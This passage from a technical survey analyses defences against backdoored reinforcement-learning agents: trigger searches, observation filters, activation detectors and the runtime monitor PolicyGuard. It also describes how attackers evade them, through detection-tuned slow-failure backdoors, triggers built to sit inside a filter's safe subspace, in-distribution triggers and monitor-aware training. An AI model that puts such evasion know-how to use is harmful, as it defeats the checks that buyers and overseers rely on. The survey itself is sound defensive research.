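A search that measures harm by the agent's reward misses harm that doesn't affect the reward. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active. For example, a warehouse robot might respond to a trigger by parking in front of a fire exit for a minute and still finish its deliveries on time. The defender can write its own failure rule to detect such harm, as the mobile operator did for slower data rates, but only if it thinks of the harm first.

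Even a harm that lowers the reward may be too small to notice. In the mobile network, triggers were harder to find when phones were close to the base station, because the strong signal hid the effect of a bad decision. When phones were far from the station, Plan2Cleanse found triggers on 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40%.

An attacker can exploit this by building a backdoor that makes the agent fail slowly, as Guo and colleagues did. They trained a failing policy, ran PolicyCleanse on the result, and made the policy less harmful if the search found a trigger or more harmful if it didn't. After 10 to 13 rounds, they had an agent that escaped detection in each of the four contests. Evading detection made the attack much weaker. Triggered agents took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, and in three of the contests they hardly failed more often than without the trigger.

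Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use such a backdoor. This is plausible for a race that lasts a few seconds, but less convincing for a trading program or a traffic controller, where a small loss repeated for months could be the attacker's goal.

Rare and exact triggers cause a different problem, because a guided search is no better than a blind one until some move has an effect. Guo and Huang found that PolicyCleanse did no better than chance on hard-coded backdoors. Chen and colleagues tested Plan2Cleanse only on learned backdoors, so its performance on hard-coded ones is unknown, but its tree search also has no guidance until a move has an effect. They acknowledge that it may miss improbable triggers and recommend repeating the search with other seeds.

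The search may also miss a trigger because it starts from the wrong situation. A trigger that works only while a robot is carrying a load won't show up if every search starts with the robot carrying nothing. Plan2Cleanse can start from any situation the simulator can reproduce, but the buyer has to choose which ones.

Errors in the simulator can hide a trigger too. Chen and colleagues argue that their method tolerates moderate inaccuracy because it only compares short runs with each other. They tested it with noise in the rewards, which differs from errors such as wrong friction or a delayed sensor. The claim is also more plausible for four steps of lookahead than for a 60-step search, in which small errors can add up.

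### When the search finds an ordinary weakness

An inaccurate simulator can also produce false triggers, for instance if a humanoid slips because the virtual floor is smoother than the real one. Replaying the sequence in another simulator or on the real machine should expose most of these cases. It is harder to rule out that the sequence exploits a real weakness that nobody planted.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used almost the same method as PolicyCleanse on agents without backdoors. They trained an opponent against each of the published agents for several MuJoCo contests, with access only to the agent's actions. In You Shall Not Pass, where a runner has to get past a blocker, the trained blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. It still won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Training it took less than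 3% as many steps as training the runner.

The blocker won because of what the runner saw. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. An observer might easily mistake the runner's losses for a backdoor triggered by a strange body position.

PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse nevertheless reported no triggers in ordinary agents. One likely reason is that their probing opponents have less time to confuse the agent. Gleave's blocker can confuse the runner for the whole game, while a probing opponent has ten steps and must then stand still. In You Shall Not Pass, a motionless opponent won less than 1% of games against an ordinary runner, so a runner that was only briefly confused may recover.

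This protection depends on the game. In a penalty shoot-out between humanoids, motionless and randomly moving opponents won 30% to 50% of the time against ordinary agents. In sumo, one ordinary agent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle an opponent kneeling in the middle of the ring. A rule that counts every fall as a sign of a backdoor would wrongly flag this agent.

The tests with ordinary agents are also fairly small. Testing 50 ordinary agents without a false alarm shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence, by the formula for clean episodes in the previous section. A trusted agent for the same task is useful here too, because a suspicious sequence that makes both agents fall probably exploits a weakness they share rather than a backdoor.

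Repairing one failure doesn't rule out others, whatever the cause. Gleave and colleagues retrained an agent against an opponent that had beaten it. The agent learned to cope with that opponent, but a new search produced another that could beat it. After a repair, the buyer should run a new search instead of only replaying the old triggers.

### What an empty search tells the buyer

Suppose the buyer believes, before the search, that an agent of this kind has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor. Let $p$ be this prior probability and $s$ the search's sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds a trigger if there is a backdoor. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a backdoor after an empty search is

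$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

Out of 1,000 such agents, 50 would have a backdoor. With a sensitivity of 0.735, which Plan2Cleanse had on the least responsive network backdoors, the search would find about 37 of them and miss 13. It would find nothing in the 950 agents without a backdoor. So 13 of the 963 agents that passed, or about 1.4%, would have a backdoor.

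With PolicyCleanse's sensitivity of 0.121 on the same backdoors, the search would find six and miss 44, and the probability would fall only from 5% to 4.4%. If the sensitivity is zero, perhaps because the failure rule doesn't cover the harm, the probability stays at 5% however long the search runs.

False alarms change these figures very little. A false-alarm rate of 6% raises the 1.4% to 1.5%. False alarms matter mainly for the agents that fail the check, because many of those may have no backdoor.

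The buyer doesn't know what value of $s$ to use in the formula. The published figures come from backdoors that the researchers made themselves, mostly with one method, in a few simulated environments. The researchers also knew what kind of failure to look for. The buyer has a different agent, simulator and failure rule. An attacker who has read the papers can also choose a backdoor that the search is likely to miss.

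The tests also included few backdoors. Chen and colleagues used 500 seeds but only ten backdoored policies per environment. Even a search that caught all ten might miss up to 26% of backdoors made in the same way, at 95% confidence. For the buyer with a 5% prior, a sensitivity of 0.997 would reduce the probability of a backdoor to 0.016%, but the tests can't justify that figure, because a miss rate of 26% would leave the probability at 1.3%.

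Running more seeds does not reliably make up for low sensitivity, because the seeds all test the same agent with the same failure rule, search depth and simulator. If one of these prevents the first search from finding the backdoor, it will prevent the others too. Ten empty searches therefore do not justify reducing the probability of a backdoor from 5% to about one in 11 million, as they would if each seed had an independent 73.5% chance of finding the trigger.

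Suppose that the search finds 75% of backdoors on 98% of seeds and never finds the remaining 25%. The average sensitivity is still 0.735, and one empty search still leaves a 1.4% probability of a backdoor. Nine more empty searches with new seeds lower that only to 1.3%, and further searches won't lower it any more.

In general, if $s_i$ is the sensitivity for backdoor $i$, the average chance of missing a backdoor on all $k$ seeds is

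$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-s_i)^k\right] \ge \left(1-\mathbb{E}[s_i]\right)^k,$$

with equality for $k > 1$ only if every backdoor is equally easy to find. Treating the seeds as independent therefore makes an empty search look more reassuring than it is.

More seeds help if the trigger works only from some starting positions or the search was unlucky, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues, where searching with three seeds caught what one seed had missed. After the first few, the buyer would usually learn more by changing something else, such as the maximum trigger length, the failure rule or the simulator. The buyer can also estimate the search's sensitivity by planting several kinds of backdoor in its own agent for the same task and checking which ones the search finds. This takes extra training, and the buyer still learns little about kinds of backdoor it didn't think to plant. Reese and colleagues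 draw a similar lesson from the TrojAI programme, concluding that robust security needs defences at every stage of the AI supply chain.

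## Filtering observations with data from the clean environment

An agent may have a backdoor even if a search finds none, but a trigger in the observations can't work if it never reaches the agent. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (listed earlier as Provable Defense), Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore put a filter between the sensors and the agent. The defender uses clean runs to learn how observations normally vary, and the filter removes all other variation before the agent acts. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, retrain the agent or read its weights. Bharti and colleagues give the example of a car owner who distrusts a downloaded driving policy but can test-drive the car for a few days in an enclosed facility.

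### How the filter works

An observation is a list of $D$ numbers, written $s$. In Breakout, the agent receives the last four frames at 84 × 84 pixels each, so $D$ is 28,224. The defender runs the agent for $n$ clean episodes, takes one observation from each, and subtracts the average observation from all of them. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, which records which of the numbers tend to rise and fall together:

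$$\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j s_j^\top.$$

The eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_D$ of this matrix are directions at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the clean observations along $u_i$. The defender keeps the $d$ directions with the largest eigenvalues, which together form the "safe subspace". During deployment, the filter replaces each observation with its projection onto this subspace:

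$$P s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top s.$$

It then adds the average back, and the agent acts on the result.

Suppose a heating controller reads two thermometers in the same tank, each showing how many degrees the water is above or below its usual temperature. In four clean samples the thermometers agree, with readings of (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). All four entries of the covariance matrix are 2.5. Its eigenvalues are 5 in the direction (1, 1), where both readings rise together, and 0 in the direction (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. With $d = 1$ the filter keeps only the first direction, so it replaces both readings with their average.

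Now suppose the water is one degree too warm, so the true readings are (1, 1), and an attacker tampers with the thermometers.

| Attacker adds | Readings before the filter | Readings after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | (4, −2) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (3, 0) | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |

The filter removes the first trigger completely, leaves the second untouched and removes part of the third. The second passes even though no clean reading was above 2, because the filter depends only on the direction of a change, not its size. A simple range check would catch (4, 4). But if the attacker adds only one degree to each thermometer, the readings are (2, 2), which also occur in the clean data.

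### What the guarantee requires

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the agent can lose. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with $\pi^*$, $\tilde\pi$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ again standing for the ordinary and backdoored agents and the clean and poisoned environments,

$$R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde\pi \circ P, \tilde{\mathcal{E}}) \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \epsilon .$$

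Here $\tilde\pi \circ P$ is the backdoored agent behind the filter. The first term is the price of discarding some normal variation, and more data can't reduce it. The second, $\epsilon$, comes from estimating the safe subspace from a limited sample. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{C\, d\, B^2 L^2 K^4 \lVert\Sigma\rVert^2}{g^2 (1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

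where $g = \lambda_d - \lambda_{d+1}$ is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. $C$ is a constant, $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue, and $L$, $B$ and $K$ come from the assumptions below.

The most important assumption is that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. The attacker may choose a new trigger $f$ at every step, based on everything that has happened so far, but only from the directions that the projection $P$ discards. Then $P(s+f) = Ps + Pf = Ps$, and the agent acts as if there were no trigger. Clean data can't confirm this assumption, because the assumption is about what the attacker will do.

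The proof also requires the agent's action probabilities to change smoothly with what it observes:

$$\lVert \tilde\pi(s) - \tilde\pi(s') \rVert_1 \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert_2 .$$

This condition is needed because the filter slightly alters even clean observations, and a tiny alteration could otherwise change the agent's behaviour completely. A hard-coded backdoor can break the condition, because an if-statement can switch policies abruptly. A sealed program could even fail whenever its input looks filtered.

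The remaining assumptions are milder. Extreme clean observations must be rare, to a degree measured by $K$, and triggered observations must have an average size of at most $B$. The agent must also perform optimally when no trigger is present.

The abstract simplifies the sample requirement to the order of $D/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. By this formula, keeping the estimation error below 10 in Breakout takes about 28 billion clean samples, even without the factors the abstract omits. Bharti and colleagues used 32,768, so their theorem doesn't certify the filter they tested, though it does show which properties of a task make filtering harder.

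The powers of $1-\gamma$ reflect how much harm one wrong action can do. In a small example from the paper, the agent can go left for no immediate reward but a steady reward afterwards, or go right for a reward of 1 and then nothing. The attacker needs only one trigger to make it go right. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent then gets a return of 1 instead of 99.

### Where the filter worked in games

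Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari agents. The first played Boxing, taking 32 numbers from the game's memory as input, and the trigger set one of those numbers to 255. That number is always zero in normal play, so the filter's task was about as easy as possible. A buyer who noticed the unused number could have blocked it without a filter. The filter kept 24 of the 32 directions.

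The second agent played Breakout, and its trigger was a 6 × 6 patch in the top left of the picture. The patch made the agent stop moving, so it quickly lost its lives. The filter kept about 20,000 of the 28,224 directions. In both games, with enough clean samples, the filtered agent did about as well with the trigger as the unfiltered agent did without it. Each result is an average over four trials of five episodes each.

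Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) tested the filter in Q\*bert in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, with mixed results. With a suitable cut-off, an ordinary trigger worked only 18% of the time and the agent's return stayed high, although the filter left a visible smear where the trigger had been. Against a backdoor designed with the filter in mind, no cut-off both stopped the attack and preserved the agent's performance.

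*TooBadRL* (2025) reports that the filter barely affected its attack in four simulated control tasks. A score combining the agent's normal performance with the trigger's success rate fell by less than 6%. The attack changes the one number in the observation that most influences the agent. In the pendulum task, the agent receives only three numbers, all of which vary in normal operation, so the filter could probably safely discard almost nothing.

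### The missing tile

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, designed a Breakout trigger that consists of a missing tile in the wall of bricks. They call it an in-distribution trigger because it resembles a normal screen, although the game's rules prevent that particular gap from occurring.

The filter removed the simple patch but not the missing tile. With the tile trigger present, the agent's return didn't recover at any of the sample sizes tested, including the 32,768 samples that had been enough for the patch. Changing the number of directions didn't help much either. Results improved slightly above 25,000 directions, but there was no clear sign of further improvement at 28,000, where the filter removes only 224 directions.

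The likely reason is that tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so the clean data vary at every tile's position. The filter has to keep that variation so that the agent can see which tiles are left. The trigger is unusual because one tile is missing while the tiles around it remain, and a projection can't exclude such a combination while allowing each of its parts.

The filter has the same weakness against triggers made of an opponent's actions. It checks each observation separately, so it can't detect a suspicious sequence of ordinary observations, such as those produced by an opponent who stands still.

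Images from a real camera are likely to be harder to filter than a game screen. Every pixel changes when the camera is on a moving robot, while the top left of the Breakout screen hardly changes. A printed patch on the floor would probably lie partly inside the safe subspace, as the third thermometer trigger does.

### A detector that reads the agent's activations

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis suggest looking for the trigger's effect inside the network instead. They trained an agent in a version of LavaWorld where the trigger is a cross of lava squares, and recorded how strongly 64 of its neurons responded during 10,000 clean episodes. For each neuron, their best detector treated activations between the 2nd and 98th percentiles as normal. It flagged an episode if too many activations fell outside these ranges. Some do even in clean episodes, because each neuron is by definition outside its range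 4% of the time, so about 2.6 of the 64 neurons are outside at a typical clean step.

The detector flagged 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it. If one episode in 100 contained a trigger, the detector would raise about three false alarms for every triggered episode it caught. The paper reports the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered episode above a random clean one, as 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results.

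These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for a buyer. The detector learned only from clean episodes, but the researchers picked the best of nine percentile settings and up to 80 alarm levels by testing them on episodes with the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have. The test took place in LavaWorld, so it doesn't show that the detector would have caught the missing tile in Breakout. The detector also needs access to the network's internal activations, which the supplier of a sealed agent doesn't provide.

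### A filter for phone measurements

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter to a mobile-network controller like the one in the operator's threat model. The defender again can't read or retrain the agent, but can run it in a trusted test cell. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as data rate, error rate and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total. The filter keeps 20 directions, which the defender estimates from 2,048 clean observations by default.

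The method can also raise an alarm when the filter removes an unusually large part of an observation. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the amount removed from clean observations, so about one clean observation in 100 triggers the alarm.

Uddin and colleagues tested four ways of planting the backdoor: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept and BadRL. BadRL tampers with only those training steps where the choice of action matters most. Without a trigger the controller's return was about 0.17, and under attack it fell to as low as −4.7. The filter restored 100% of the lost return for all four attacks, and the alarm's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.

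However, Uddin and colleagues built these triggers to fit the filter. They started with a pattern of false measurements that looks like a bad connection, removed the part inside the safe subspace, and used the remainder as the trigger in both training and testing. The formula for the guarantee shows that the filter removes such a trigger completely. A real attacker has good reason to put the trigger inside the safe subspace instead, where the filter would leave it intact.

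They then used the whole pattern, and the filter failed against three of the four backdoors. They measured how much of a trigger lies outside the safe subspace by dividing the length of the outside part by the length of the whole trigger. The two parts are at right angles, so their shares don't add up to 100%. The trigger (3, 0) in the thermometer example has 71% of its length outside and 71% inside. The third column below follows from the second by Pythagoras' theorem.

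| Backdoor | Outside the safe subspace | Inside | Return restored by the filter | Return restored by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

In these tests the alarm was often little better than guessing. For TrojDRL, the filter even removed less from triggered observations than from clean ones. A small neural network using ratios and other relationships between the measurements told the two apart perfectly, but it was trained on labelled examples of both, which a buyer wouldn't have.

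The last column refers to a network that learns to compress and reconstruct clean observations. Unlike a projection, it can learn curved relationships, so it might reject a combination of values that are each normal on their own. Uddin and colleagues trained it only on clean data, so a buyer could do the same. The results look much better, but the task makes them hard to interpret.

### What recovery with eight clean observations shows

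Uddin and colleagues also report full recovery with $n = 8$, but they describe this as eight clean states in one place and eight clean episodes in another. Eight episodes of 50 steps would contain 400 observations, which might be enough to estimate 20 directions. Eight single observations would be too few, because they span at most seven directions once the defender subtracts their average. A filter that keeps only those directions discards at least 153 of the 160.

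If the controller still does well after losing that much information, it probably doesn't need it. The controller has only two actions, one that maintains service and one that degrades it. Degrading service always incurs a fixed penalty, so always maintaining it would be a good policy. In Breakout, by contrast, the agent has to see where the ball is.

The returns point the same way. With the penalty set to 0, the attack left the controller with a return of −0.16. With a penalty of 0.12 per step, the return was −4.91. Over 50 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty alone adds up to

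$$0.12 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 4.74,$$

which accounts for nearly the whole difference. The measured harm is therefore mostly the penalty for choosing the wrong action, with little sign of that action making the simulated network worse.

In a further experiment, Uddin and colleagues estimated the subspace from data in which 10% of the observations were triggered. This subspace was on average about 79° from the clean one, close to the 90° at which the two would have nothing in common. Recovery was still 100% with triggers made to fit the original filter. This again suggests that the filter could pass almost anything to the controller as long as it removed the trigger.

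So the result with eight observations is evidence that the filter can stop a removable trigger in a task where one action is always right. It gives very little information about how many clean observations a controller would need if the right action depended on the measurements. The autoencoder's success has the same limitation, because it would have done well even if it had turned every input into some normal-looking observation.

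The contaminated data did reduce recovery for BadRL with the whole pattern as the trigger, from 99.9% to 0%, because the filter had learned the trigger as normal variation. This is another reason for the operator to avoid using recordings from its live network.

### Choosing how many directions to keep

The filter removes information the agent needs if $d$ is too small and keeps directions an attacker can use if $d$ is too large. Bharti and colleagues saw performance fall in both cases and chose $d$ by looking for a sharp drop in the list of eigenvalues.

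The buyer should look for this drop on a logarithmic scale, where the largest drop is the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100, 40, 20, 10 and 0.001. The largest ratio comes after the fourth value, where normal variation almost ends. The largest difference, 60, comes after the first value, and keeping only one direction would discard three that the agent may well depend on. Uddin and colleagues state a rule that would also keep only one, because it uses the largest difference between the square roots of the eigenvalues, although they used 20 directions in their experiments.

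The variance may also drop only because the sample is too small. With $n$ observations, no more than $n-1$ directions can show any variance, so a sharp fall at that point is not evidence about the environment. Keeping 20,000 directions in Breakout requires more than 20,000 different observations, so the 12,000 clean steps that Chen and colleagues quote for an Atari game would be too few. The buyer can repeat the estimate with a fresh batch of episodes. If the drop moves, or the filter removes much more from the new observations than from the old ones, the estimate needs more data.

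The buyer can easily measure how much the filter reduces normal performance, because this doesn't require a trigger. The buyer runs the agent in the clean environment with several values of $d$ and compares each return with the unfiltered one. The smallest $d$ with an acceptable difference is a sensible starting point, since each extra direction could let more of a trigger through. The buyer should also try a filter that always shows the agent the average observation. If the score hardly changes, as would probably happen in the two-action network task, the buyer can't use this test to tell whether the filter preserves useful information.

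A filter can keep average performance acceptable and still remove information the agent needs to avoid an accident. Suppose a warehouse robot sees a forklift in one observation out of 1,000, and the forklift shifts the observation by one unit in a direction that nothing else affects. The variance in that direction is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an equally large shift that is present half the time. A filter that ranks directions by variance will drop the forklift's direction first, and the robot may then hit the forklift even with no attacker involved. Rare but important scenes therefore need separate tests with the filter on.

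The filter must also be fast enough. For the network controller, it needs about 6,400 multiplications per decision, which is negligible. For Breakout, applying the full projection matrix takes about 800 million multiplications, which may be too many for a small robot's computer. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis report that running the method on Breakout took several days, longer than training the agent.

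Finally, the buyer can add patterns to clean observations and measure how much of each remains after filtering. This requires only the filter and takes seconds. For an operator worried about a malicious phone, the first patterns to try are plausible false reports, such as a weak signal with a high error rate. If most of such a report remains, the operator needs a different defence against that phone, even if the filter removes a patch from the corner of a game screen.

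## Flagging suspicious steps while the agent runs

The observation filter misses triggers made of an opponent's ordinary moves, so a buyer may also want a monitor that checks the agent's behaviour. The buyer records how the agent behaves when no trigger is present and fits a statistical model to the recordings. During deployment, the monitor compares each step with that model and raises an alarm if the step doesn't fit. The buyer doesn't have to find the trigger beforehand, but the monitor can only catch triggered behaviour that looks different from normal behaviour.

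The monitor also has to react quickly. Guo and Huang found that their backdoored agents typically failed only after at least seven bad steps in a row in Atari games and ten in the MuJoCo contests. Their method, PolicyGuard, therefore scores each step as it happens.

### How PolicyGuard models normal behaviour

PolicyGuard learns from 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps. Each step consists of an observation and the action the agent took. It's often impossible to judge a step without knowing what came before it, since moving the paddle left in Breakout makes sense only if the ball is heading that way. PolicyGuard therefore uses a recurrent network, which processes an episode in order and updates a summary after every step. If $x_t$ is the observation and action at step $t$, the summary is

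$$h_t = \phi(x_t, h_{t-1}),$$

where $\phi$ is the network. The summary is a list of 256 numbers for Atari games and 128 for the MuJoCo contests.

A Gaussian process then uses the summaries to predict the episode's final reward. This kind of model predicts by comparing a new case with known examples, and it gives every prediction a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. PolicyGuard measures the similarity of two summaries by

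$$k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h - h' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical summaries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length $\ell$ determines how fast it falls.

PolicyGuard uses the variance of the model's prediction as its suspicion score. Suppose the model has only one example, $z$, and the data contain no noise. The variance at a new summary $h$ is then $1 - k(h,z)^2$. It is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at a distance of $2\ell$. Beyond that it stays close to 1, because the example barely affects the prediction.

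Comparing every new step with up to four million recorded ones would take too long, so the model learns a small set of representative points $z_1, \dots, z_M$. (The paper gives $M$ as 600 in one place and as 100 for Atari in another.) Leaving aside the whole-episode comparison described below, the score is

$$U = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k} + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\Sigma K^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

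Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the similarities between the new step and the representative points, and $K$ contains those among the points themselves. The subtracted term is the reduction in uncertainty from the clean data. The last term adds some back because the model has only estimated the values at the representative points, with covariance $\Sigma$.

The formula contains no reward, and rewards influence the score only through training, when the network learns summaries that help predict them. The score measures how unfamiliar a step is, so it can flag an excellent but unusual move and may miss a harmful one that resembles normal play.

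### Scoring a step before the episode ends

The Gaussian process compares single steps, but it also compares whole episodes, using a second summary computed from the final one, $h_T$. At step 50 of a 200-step episode, the monitor doesn't have $h_T$ yet. PolicyGuard fills the gap by taking the agent's real history and adding the rest of a recorded clean episode:

$$x_1, \dots, x_t, \tilde x^{(i)}_{t+1}, \dots, \tilde x^{(i)}_T.$$

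It does this with many recordings and computes the variance at step $t$ for each one. The final score is the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the variances and averages the rest. If eight recordings give 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60, the interquartile mean is 0.04. The ordinary mean would be 0.11, mostly because of the 0.60 from one recording that didn't match.

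The borrowed steps don't follow from what has just happened, so the ball may jump across the screen at the join. They can't change $h_t$, since the network runs forwards in time. They affect only the whole-episode comparison, as the single-step comparison uses only real history. Detection was best with at least 64 borrowed futures and noticeably worse with fewer.

### Results with learned and hard-coded backdoors

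Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on backdoors triggered by 3 × 3 patches in three Atari games and by opponents' moves in four MuJoCo contests. The test set had 10,000 steps, half from ordinary agents and half from backdoored ones. For the backdoored agents, they used only the first four steps after the trigger appeared, when there might still be time to intervene. They then repeated the tests with hard-coded backdoors.

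The table gives the average AUROC for each type of trigger. SCALE-UP is a defence from image classification that multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the output stays the same.

| Method | Patch, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, learned | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (B3D if hard-coded) | 0.714 | 0.500 | – | – |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
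| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

STRIP did best on learned patches, so a buyer who can see the action probabilities and worries mainly about patches may prefer it. PolicyGuard did best on opponents' moves overall, although SHINE beat it in the ant race by 0.781 to 0.766. In another experiment, which varied the length of the opponent's trigger, PolicyGuard's reported score for ants was above 0.85 at every length, which is hard to reconcile with 0.766.

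With hard-coded backdoors, four of the six methods dropped to chance. Guo and Huang explain that these backdoors bypass the network's learned parameters, so a search for the trigger has no signal to follow. This explanation fits B3D and PolicyCleanse, whose searches get no guidance until they happen to try the exact trigger.

The explanation fits STRIP and SCALE-UP less well, because neither tries to reconstruct a trigger. STRIP blends the suspicious picture with other pictures and checks whether the agent keeps giving the same answer. A learned trigger often survives blending or a change of brightness, but an exact if-statement no longer matches the altered patch, so the normal policy takes over and the agent responds as it would to any other altered picture.

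PolicyGuard monitors the agent's behaviour as it runs, without altering the input or searching for the trigger. Once an attacker presents the trigger, PolicyGuard can observe the failing policy's behaviour, whether the attacker trained that policy into the network or attached it with an if-statement. This is an advantage for the buyer of a sealed program. But the comparison with PolicyCleanse and B3D is a little unfair, because those methods try to find triggers before deployment. Guo and Huang gave them only the clean environment and judged them on how well they labelled individual steps.

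The results also don't show whether PolicyGuard reacts to the agent's behaviour or to the patch. Its input includes the picture, and a patch that never appeared in the clean runs is unfamiliar even if the agent ignores it. Guo and Huang don't report scores for an ordinary agent that sees the same patch. The difference hardly matters for catching attacks, but it matters for false alarms, because a harmless sticker on a wall might also set off the monitor.

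### The source of the clean runs

The paper is unclear about which agents supplied the clean episodes. The introduction and method section say the episodes came from the suspect agent. The description of the experiments says all the policies in the test were "held-out" from those used to train the Gaussian process. An appendix says both ordinary and backdoored agents supplied episodes, which were then split into training and test sets.

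A buyer can easily record the suspect agent. If the method needs recordings of other agents, the buyer has to obtain trustworthy agents for the same task, which is often impossible. A model built from those recordings may also flag harmless differences in playing style.

The published scores also depend on which agents supplied the clean episodes. As described, the test compares steps by ordinary agents with triggered steps by backdoored ones. If the clean episodes came from ordinary agents, a backdoored agent might look unfamiliar even without a trigger, because it was trained separately. PolicyGuard would then seem better at spotting triggers than it is. Clean episodes from the backdoored agents would make it seem worse, because the ordinary agents' steps would look less familiar. Testing untriggered steps by the backdoored agents would show how much of the score comes from the trigger,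 but the description doesn't include any.

A buyer's safest course is to record episodes of the suspect agent, fit the model to most of them, and measure false alarms on the rest. The published AUROC would then be only a rough guide to how many attacks the monitor catches.

### What the separation theorem assumes

Guo and Huang also state a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected score than ordinary ones. Its most important condition appears in the appendix. If $h^{\text{trg}}$ is the summary of a triggered step and $h$ that of an ordinary step, then for some $\delta > 0$,

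$$\min_i \lVert h^{\text{trg}} - z_i \rVert > \min_i \lVert h - z_i \rVert + \delta.$$

The condition requires the triggered step to lie farther from the nearest representative point. The score is meant to measure distance from the clean data, so the condition assumes most of the theorem's conclusion.

The rest of the proof also has a gap. It assumes that the triggered step is farther than an ordinary step from every representative point, not just the nearest, and concludes that its variance must be higher. This doesn't follow in general, because the inverse matrix $K^{-1}$ can have negative entries. Take $\ell = 1$ and $\Sigma = 0$, with two representative points at (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0). An ordinary step at (0, 1) is 1.005 away from both. A triggered step at (−1.15, 0) is farther from both, at distances of 1.05 and 1.25, but its variance is only 0.38, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary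 step. The model can estimate from two neighbouring points how the function changes along the line through them, so it can extrapolate better along that line than perpendicular to it.

The example is artificial, and a step several lengths $\ell$ away from all the points will have a variance close to 1 anyway. In practice, it matters more whether the network puts triggered steps that far away. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that in image classification, a network trained together with a Gaussian process can give familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly the same summary. This "feature collapse" keeps the variance low for both. The paper also shows that the usual training objective, which PolicyGuard uses too, encourages the collapse.

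They trained one such model on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested whether its uncertainty could distinguish such photographs from pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.498, although the model classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly. With a network constrained to approximately preserve distances between inputs, the AUROC rose to 0.959. The second network also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. Guo and Huang don't list such a constraint among their settings.

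PolicyGuard's AUROC scores show that its summaries didn't collapse completely for the triggers tested. In a two-dimensional plot of the summaries, the triggered steps also formed separate clusters. These results are better evidence than the theorem, but only for random patches and random opponent moves. The Alan Turing Institute's *Neural Watchdog*, an open-source detection tool, includes an in-distribution trigger designed to be harder to notice. If the trigger looks normal, PolicyGuard can detect the attack only from the agent's actions, and one wrong turn may be an ordinary move in a slightly different situation.

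A buyer can look for collapse without having a trigger. It can replace the actions in a few consecutive steps of held-out clean episodes with random ones, then score those steps again. If the scores barely rise, the summaries probably contain too little information about the agent's actions.

### Attackers who know about the monitor

Guo and Huang tested two ways of evading PolicyGuard. For two humanoid contests, they assumed that the attacker has the Gaussian process and can use it to choose less suspicious behaviour. The attacker adds noise to the agent's normal actions until the noisy actions score about 0.035, the same as ordinary steps, and then trains the agent to act this way after a trigger.

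The agent didn't learn the backdoor with the usual 20% of training data poisoned, or with 40%. Above 40%, the attack began to work, but the agent played much worse without the trigger, and the triggered steps scored well above normal. Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker can't combine a working attack, good normal play and low scores on the triggered steps.

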